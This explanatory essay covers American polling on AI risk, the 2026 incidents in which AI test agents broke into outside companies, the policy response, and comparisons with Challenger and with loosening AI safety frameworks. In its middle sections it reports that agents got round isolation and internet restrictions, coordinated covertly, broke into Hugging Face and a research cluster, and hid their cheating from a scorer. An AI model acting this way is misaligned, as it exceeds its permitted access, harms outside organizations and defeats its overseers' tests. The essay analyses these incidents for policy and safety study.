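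Young adults' views are harder to reconcile with normalization. In Annenberg's summer survey, people under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to be heavy users of AI (37% compared with 21%), but also more likely to expect it to have a negative impact (47% compared with 30%). Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the rise over the last year was the largest of any age group.

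### Worried, but about other things first

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

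Those figures imply that believing in the danger barely affects how people rank it. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% both think so and leave AI out of their top two, about 2% think so and include it:

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

That is almost the same as the 6% among voters in general. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% would be very low among people who expect humanity to die out. Still, it is too strong to say they don't care, because a person struggling with rent can care about extinction and name prices first, especially if they think the disaster is decades away.

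Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to change this. Jain and Yank-Jacobs noted as evidence that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

AI was still well behind the leading issues in the November midterm elections. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI, immigration and health care. The figures come from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *How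 key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Voters chose one issue in this poll but two in The Argument's, so the results can't show whether AI's salience had risen since June.

Data centers probably did become a more salient issue. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while opinion on AI's overall impact hardly changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their community. A data center has an address, an owner and neighbours who pay electricity bills, so it is easier to campaign against than a gradual rise in AI's abilities. People may therefore oppose AI most strongly where it is most visible, and objections to a noisy data center may have little to do with whether the AI systems inside it are safe.

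### Other countries

Americans aren't unusually worried about AI compared with people in other English-speaking countries. In a YouGov comparison, people in Western English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than western Europeans. YouGov also found that only 9% to 16% of people in each country put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The 45% figure for Americans isn't comparable because it comes from a question about AI alone.

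In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it and 24% thought it positive for humanity. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern in Britain too. Because Britain has different politics and a different job market, American partisanship is less likely to explain the whole American trend. But few polls outside the United States have tracked opinion for long, and these figures don't show how opinion changed as AI spread.

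### Which prediction fits?

The three longest American survey series on general concern about AI and extinction ended within one percentage point of their 2023 levels. Pew's figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, YouGov's went from 46% to 45%, and Gallup's from 40% to 39%. Neither normalization in its simple form nor sensitization fits the whole period well. Normalization fits the answers to two of these questions from 2023 to early 2025, as well as the opinions of people aged 50 to 64. Sensitization fits the period since early 2025, especially among young adults.

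A moving baseline could still explain why concern is no higher than in 2023 although AI is far more capable. But as with climate change, no poll can show how much worry the extra danger deserves. There is some evidence that people notice the speed of change. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests they have not got used to its progress.

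On some poll questions, concern is already so high that it has little room to rise. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 81% were concerned about misleading deepfakes, 7% were unconcerned and 12% weren't sure. Since 63% were already "very concerned", most people couldn't have given a stronger answer even if deepfakes got worse. This limit affects the extinction question less, as 38% said they were not very or not at all concerned.

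Fear of job losses may also be driving overall concern about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's polls. Among people under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%, and their general concern about AI rose too. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in one year. If most people worry mainly about work, the rise in overall concern could reflect news about layoffs and be no evidence of whether the public has got used to the risk of dangerous AI systems.

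Yet the share of workers who fear for their own jobs has stayed at about 35% in YouGov's polls since 2023, although it rose in Quinnipiac's between 2025 and 2026. Many people apparently expect AI to take other people's jobs. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking the same people every year about jobs, extinction and their own use of AI. Annenberg's panel has begun to do part of this, but its two waves so far are only four months apart.

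## The AI break-ins of summer 2026 and what followed

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into several companies, and Americans' answers to pollsters had hardly changed. Researchers and campaigners had argued for years about whether such incidents would prompt governments to act.

### Do warning shots work?

Many people who want governments to regulate AI expect a visible accident to bring that about. They reason that the danger sounds like science fiction, and that legislators respond more easily to a failure that has happened than to a forecast. They often cite Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet progress in rockets and bombs, but the satellite alarmed them. Within a year Congress passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's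 budget had roughly tripled. But Americans reacted by racing harder, which makes Sputnik an awkward example for people who want AI to slow down.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that no such moment will come, citing the chatbot, code-named Sydney, that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. In long conversations, Sydney threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept adjusting the program, while users set Sydney's outbursts to music and shared them as jokes.

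Gwern argues that a warning shot, by definition, hurts nobody, so a weak AI system's attempt at manipulation will look clumsy or even adorable, like a small child's threat to kill someone. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has that assurance about AI. The company fixes the particular fault, the public gets used to the behaviour, and anyone who lists the near misses is told that none of them led to disaster. Gwern also thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular, because people who promise to worry after one are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

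This account explains well how people dismiss a harmless failure, but it is hard to test because almost any reaction short of panic fits it. It also does not cover events that do a little real harm.

Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. She thinks a shock can work, but only on people who are already persuaded. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Each hospital reports its deaths separately, one blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people have moved on by the time investigators find the cause. She thinks an event works as a warning if people already know that it would confirm the danger, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked that way on Elmore. She knew the academic debate about whether machines could ever master human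 language, and within months of seeing one do it she had left her job to campaign.

Her view is easier to check than Gwern's. If she is right, the response to a shock should come mostly from people who already had a position on AI, and the rest of the public should hardly react.

### What the agents did

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

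The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got round both restrictions and shared what they learned on an improvised message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. They entered Hugging Face's systems looking for solutions and clues to how the scoring worked, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert on 19 July led the company to stop them.

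The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the right answer. They expected that the scorer might reject it because of how they had got it, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that.

The main outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. METR took no payment, but the agreement with OpenAI covered only what the agents did and why, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's word about its safeguards, the extent of the damage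 and the quality of its own investigation.

Other companies then looked at their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta disclosed a break-in the next day, and Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes the company comparing it to the earlier cases. According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper report, that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. The models reportedly took no information.

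On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. The known break-ins had therefore been spread over about half a year, but the public learned of them within two months and experienced them as a sudden wave.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had treated its cases mainly as operational failures, because a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the internet and Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real too readily. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real behaviour.

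### The response up to December 2026

Most of the activity was in the United States. The table separates binding rules from proposals and shows which measures were under way before July.

| Date | Event | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's incident-reporting law takes effect | Binding, and older than the disclosures |
| July | Illinois adopts a similar law | Binding from 2027, and written before the disclosures |
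| 22 July | Two members of Congress unveil an AI measure | Proposed |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the government to back work on ways to slow AI research | A request |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Demands for a briefing and for OpenAI to keep its data |
| September | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support a slowdown | Voluntary |
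| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI | Proposed |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies must answer; the inquiry continues |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | They take control in January 2027 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Undecided |
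| January 2027 | New York's reporting law is due to take effect | Binding, and older than the disclosures |

None of the new proposals had become law by early December, and the FTC and California relied on existing powers. The FTC is using its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

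Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, made the fastest proposal. They unveiled it the day after OpenAI's admission, so they must have had most of it ready. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, policymakers in Washington were less interested in how the break-in had happened than in using the moment to revive AI legislation. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this response.

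Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the older state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the four kinds of incident that the laws cover involve actual harm to people or property on a scale that the break-in didn't reach. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model used deception against its own developer. When the two lawyers wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Greenblatt and his colleagues later found that many of the agents had tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer but that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people, so the legal question is still open.

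OpenAI and Anthropic made non-binding statements about pacing AI. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote of pacing AI's capabilities "when needed". Anthropic said it supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing.

### Did people get used to the break-ins?

The break-in at Hugging Face was not the first sign of trouble. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several earlier ones that officials mostly ignored:

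- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the news had moved on.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The press hardly covered it.
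- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The July break-in was a far bigger story than these earlier incidents, whereas simple habituation would have made it a smaller one. The essay's explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which people regard as authorities on the subject, made a point of saying in July that the incidents mattered. The break-in also made a better story. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that the way a company announces an incident can influence how much alarm it causes.

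Nobody seems to have published counts of the coverage each break-in received, so we can't say whether the later ones drew less. Reporters did start to number them, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called Meta's the third case in recent weeks. Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, used a mild word for a case in which three companies' systems were entered. The 3 August letters went to OpenAI, though Anthropic had disclosed three cases four days earlier. Fatigue need not be the reason, because OpenAI's agents had done something more serious. The subject was still getting coverage in late October, when the Associated Press published Ortutay (2026), *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*.

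Some reactions were close to what Gwern had predicted. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst joking that Anthropic was boasting, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." In SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, a security specialist calls OpenAI's break-in a marketing success. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents simply lacked proper restrictions and that journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were.

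Most of these sceptics, however, blamed careless companies rather than concluding that AI was safe. One security expert quoted in Lawfare called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." That reading undercuts the talk of rogue machines, but it is also a reason to regulate the people who run the tests, and California's lawsuit rests on much the same complaint. Gwern predicted that people would take a failure as proof of safety. Few of the critics have done so yet, though more may if a year passes without a worse event.

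Elmore's prediction did better. Those who reacted fastest included legislators with a measure ready and AI workers who already knew the arguments, while the general public's poll answers barely changed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But in late July, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. The evidence is thin, though, because if public opinion simply moves slowly, it would look the same whether or not preparation matters.

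### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two nuclear accidents are useful comparisons because the same industry had a shock twice in seven years and governments responded very differently.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and mistakes by operators partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but about 140,000 people left the area. Many Americans already had an idea of what such an accident meant, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar one, had opened 12 days earlier. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed reactors, tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries sent observers and drew lessons, but no proposal for a treaty made progress,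 and Americans could fix the faults at home.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted to an accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. It evacuated about 116,000 people that year. Governments across Europe had to check food and farmland for contamination that had come from another country without warning. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other sets out how states help each other after an accident.

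The negotiators could move quickly because the subject was narrow and much of the drafting was already done. In the mid-1980s the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance, which the negotiators turned into treaties. A much more contentious convention on reactor safety took until 1994. Severity alone doesn't explain the response either. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

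### Five conditions, applied to 2026

Comparing these accidents with the ozone hole and recent pandemics suggests that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions: an institution that can bring states together, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. Chernobyl met all five by the summer of 1986. Three Mile Island had clear attribution and a competent regulator but caused no damage abroad. Because the list was drawn from these cases, its fit with them is weak evidence that it is right. The 2026 break-ins are a new case that can help test it.

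AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had technical staff, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. The nearest thing to an international record of the break-ins is a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of its entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's views. The United States also had no AI counterpart to the nuclear regulator that tightened reactor rules in 1979, which is partly why the response went through consumer protection law and a state lawsuit.

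It was unusually clear whose models were responsible. OpenAI named its own five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the other companies also admitted their cases, so the confusion in Elmore's hospital story didn't arise. People still disagree about the cause. Governments could demand better isolation if badly built tests were to blame, but would need to limit the models themselves if the fault lies in how they reason, as Anthropic now partly believes.

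The harm was small and fell mainly on companies. Hugging Face has users worldwide, but no government had to evacuate people or destroy food. The attack on Mexico's agencies did far more damage across a border, but people directed it, so it was easy to treat as ordinary crime. No event in 2026 combined serious harm abroad with AI agents acting on their own.

Politicians in the United States were partly aligned across party lines, but countries were poorly aligned with one another. Lieu and Moran belong to different parties, but all 15 of the attorneys general were Republicans. A Democratic Congress may be more willing to legislate, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the G20, a group of large economies, was heading for a clash over AI rules,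 while Beijing was setting out its own demands before a summit with the United States.

Only the smaller problem, reporting, had a solution ready. Arnold and Llerena describe changes to reporting laws that a legislature could adopt quickly, such as covering models that companies use only internally and requiring reports before anyone is hurt. A notification agreement between states, like the one reached in 1986, would be a modest extension of those changes. Slowing AI development is harder because each country would need to verify that its rivals had slowed too. The employees who signed the July letter asked governments to help develop tools for this, which implies that the tools weren't ready. American and Soviet negotiators had the same difficulty verifying limits on underground nuclear tests in 1959, and they reached a treaty in 1963 by excluding those tests.

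## Drift inside organizations: the Space Shuttle and AI companies' safety thresholds

Most people learn of AI's failures from the news, months after engineers and managers at the companies have seen the test results. But insiders can get used to a danger too, and the best-documented case is the American space shuttle.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost a decade studying the decision to launch it and introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had begun by looking for managers who broke them to keep to a schedule. Their official procedures had let them accept a little more damage each year.

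### O-ring damage, flight by flight

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments. Two rubber O-rings, about 7 mm thick, sealed each joint against gas hotter than 3,000 °C. The secondary ring backed up the primary. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What they and NASA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a primary ring | An isolated fault in the putty that shielded the ring |
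| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Acceptable, because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had still sealed in a test |
| August 1984 | Soot had got past a primary ring for the first time | Acceptable, because the soot was slight |
| January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings of two joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring, after record cold | Acceptable, though the next flight might show the same |
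| April 1985 | A primary ring had burned through, and its secondary ring had lost 0.8 mm | A formal block on launches, which a NASA manager waived for every later flight |

Vaughan found the same sequence each time. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially recorded it as a higher risk, studied it, and officially accepted the risk, and then NASA launched again. The engineers' reasons were technical and not foolish. For example, they believed that the jet of gas stopped by itself once the pressure on both sides of the ring evened out.

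But NASA's standard for a normal flight loosened. In 1981 it required undamaged rings. By 1984 it allowed damage if a test ring had survived worse, and by the summer of 1985 it allowed a primary ring to fail completely as long as the secondary one held. NASA had already recorded in 1982 that the secondary ring might not work as a backup, because the joint tended to open when the booster ignited.

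Managers spoke of a "safety factor" because the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the point of failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings weren't designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next.

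Feynman's point can be put in numbers. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still have been

(1 − 0.04)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

A safe record of that length is therefore quite likely even if the danger is enormous, so it could not support the 1 in 100,000 figure that Feynman heard from NASA's management.

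### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch. Temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing, and the engineers advised against flying with rings colder than 12 °C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers answered that soot had also got past a ring at 24 °C, and that Thiokol was in effect writing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their own engineers and approved the flight.

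Before every earlier launch, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Vaughan blames the managers less than most writers do. In NASA's culture, anyone making a technical argument was expected to have hard numbers, and the engineers' case was weak on paper, partly because they had themselves approved the earlier cold launch as an acceptable risk.

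The discussion focused on the flights with damage, which had happened in both cold and warm weather. Data on the flights without damage were also available, and including them shows a clear link between cold and damage. All four launches with joints below 18 °C had damaged rings in the joints between segments, compared with three of about 20 warmer launches.

The engineers closest to the joint were still alarmed. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice-president that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew if it didn't make the joint a priority. But the organization's official standard had changed, and one engineer's worry was not enough to change it back.

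### Columbia

After the accident NASA redesigned the joint, and the new one worked for the rest of the programme. But NASA had not learned a more general lesson, as became clear on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

The shuttle's original specifications did not allow any foam to hit it. Foam fell off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which investigators had usable pictures, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Managers ordered a study but let two more shuttles fly before it was finished. The second was Columbia, which was hit by foam from the same part of the tank.

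While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the wing. Managers dropped the requests because nobody could show that the pictures were necessary. The investigators saw that, as in 1986, engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

This looks like a clear failure to learn the lesson. NASA had fixed the O-rings but still treated survival as proof of safety. The evidence isn't entirely independent, though, because Vaughan advised the Columbia investigators and helped write the chapter that compares the two accidents.

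### Does hindsight make drift look obvious?

In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events. Those he told how an event had ended thought that ending had been more likely than those he didn't tell, and believed they would have foreseen it. Readers of the O-ring table above know that Challenger was lost, which makes every row look like a step towards the disaster.

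At the time, the O-rings were one worry among thousands. By 2003 the shuttle had about 4,200 parts and systems whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of them. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. Because most of the dangerous parts flew under waivers, a waiver was almost useless as a sign of which part would fail.

This doesn't clear NASA, since engineers had warned about the O-rings and the foam beforehand, but it limits what the two accidents can establish. Organizations change their standards based on experience all the time, and usually that is just learning. Telling learning from drift without a disaster requires records that people wrote before they knew the outcome.

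### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They take four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers and look for each in the AI industry.

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, while AI companies compete with one another and the United States competes with China.
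- False assurance comes from past success. A company releases a model, nothing terrible happens, and the release becomes the argument for releasing a stronger one.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, without anyone hiding anything. Safety researchers and product managers sit in different teams and see different information.
- Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on those they regulate. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the American aviation regulator. AI companies likewise write their own safety rules, run the tests and judge the results.

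The descriptions fit, but they would fit most industries. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways, which found signs of the same dynamics in every sector. Most organizations in those sectors go most years without a catastrophe. The paper's cases are Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor and the 737 MAX, all of them disasters, so they can't show how often drift ends in one. The researchers acknowledge this, and chose the cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. Nobody documents organizations that avoid disaster in the same detail.

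They concede other weaknesses too. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring is missing, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI system's reliability. AI researchers also talk about these risks far more than NASA's engineers did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness helps much while the structure stays the same. The evidence of drift they list, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their rules, would also appear if companies were learning under difficult conditions.

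They do propose a way to tell learning from drift. They expect a company that is learning to change its rules when it discovers something about safety, and one that is drifting to change them in response to competitors' actions and make them steadily more permissive.

### Old rules beside new ones

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which state the safeguards they will apply at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Companies date their versions, so anyone can compare them without knowing the eventual outcome.

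| Date and company | Earlier rule | Later rule | How close was the company to needing the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests at least every three months | Full tests at least every six months | It had just missed the three-month deadline |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Nothing about rivals | It may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Its models were close to the "high" level for biology |
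| May 2025, Anthropic | Stricter security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Eight days before it first applied the stricter security |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | The strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry | Two weeks after it wrote that one threshold was getting hard to rule out |

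Anthropic's 2024 change could have been a sensible correction or a loosening of the standard to match what the company was already doing. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and listed three other lapses, including tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. NASA rarely volunteered such information. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between tests, on the grounds that three months had forced its teams to rush. Nothing suggests that any model was near a dangerous level at the time, so it mattered little whether the change was a correction or a loosening.

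OpenAI's clause is explicitly about competitors, so Barkett and colleagues would count it as drift. OpenAI gave its reasons publicly and said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It added the clause two months after saying that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological weapons, and three months before it first treated a model as "high" risk in biology. Outsiders were not reassured. Coggins and colleagues titled their 2025 analysis *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

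Anthropic's narrowing of its security rule in May 2025 fits the pattern of drift best. Anthropic called it a minor revision of a footnote. It reasoned that the main danger at that level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. This may well be right, but if so, it was also right when the company wrote the stricter version. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, objected at the time that a company shouldn't lower its requirements just before it has to meet them.

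### The end of the pause commitment

The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

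Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, describe an escape clause in the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers missed the clause, which was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct them. As in the O-ring table, Anthropic first widened the exception and later made it the rule.

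Anthropic also removed a threshold on 24 February 2026. Under the 2025 version of its policy, if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had contained the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

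Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons at length:

- Thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and stronger models were out before the trial ended.
- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

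Blurry thresholds and impossible safeguards are findings about safety, but the political climate and pressure from competitors are not. An executive cited that pressure to TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Outsiders disagreed about the change. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but later changed their minds. They reason that if Anthropic had kept the promise and a rival had pulled ahead, Anthropic would have used the escape clause and been tempted to claim that its model added little risk. They prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one the company wouldn't keep. They also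 note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to redact.

Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about timing. A threshold is meant to settle a decision before the pressure arrives, and it settles much less if it can be rewritten when the pressure comes. The test from Barkett and colleagues doesn't help much here, because Anthropic's safety argument is that the world becomes less safe when a careful company falls behind its competitors. A change made for that reason follows both safety thinking and rivalry, and dating the versions can't separate the two.

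The later changes don't all go in the same direction. Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, according to its policy page. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to watch over the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews. Another revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which the company says now tracks the danger better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company also met a public goal nearly three months early. It had promised to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards, one that matched all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by January 2027.

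### What METR's reviewers found

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, an outside check of a kind the 737 MAX lacked. However, Anthropic can redact what METR publishes.

In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly.

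In October METR reviewed the next report's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Its reviewers were inclined to agree, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". NASA had similarly been reassured by an absence of disaster whose causes would not necessarily last.

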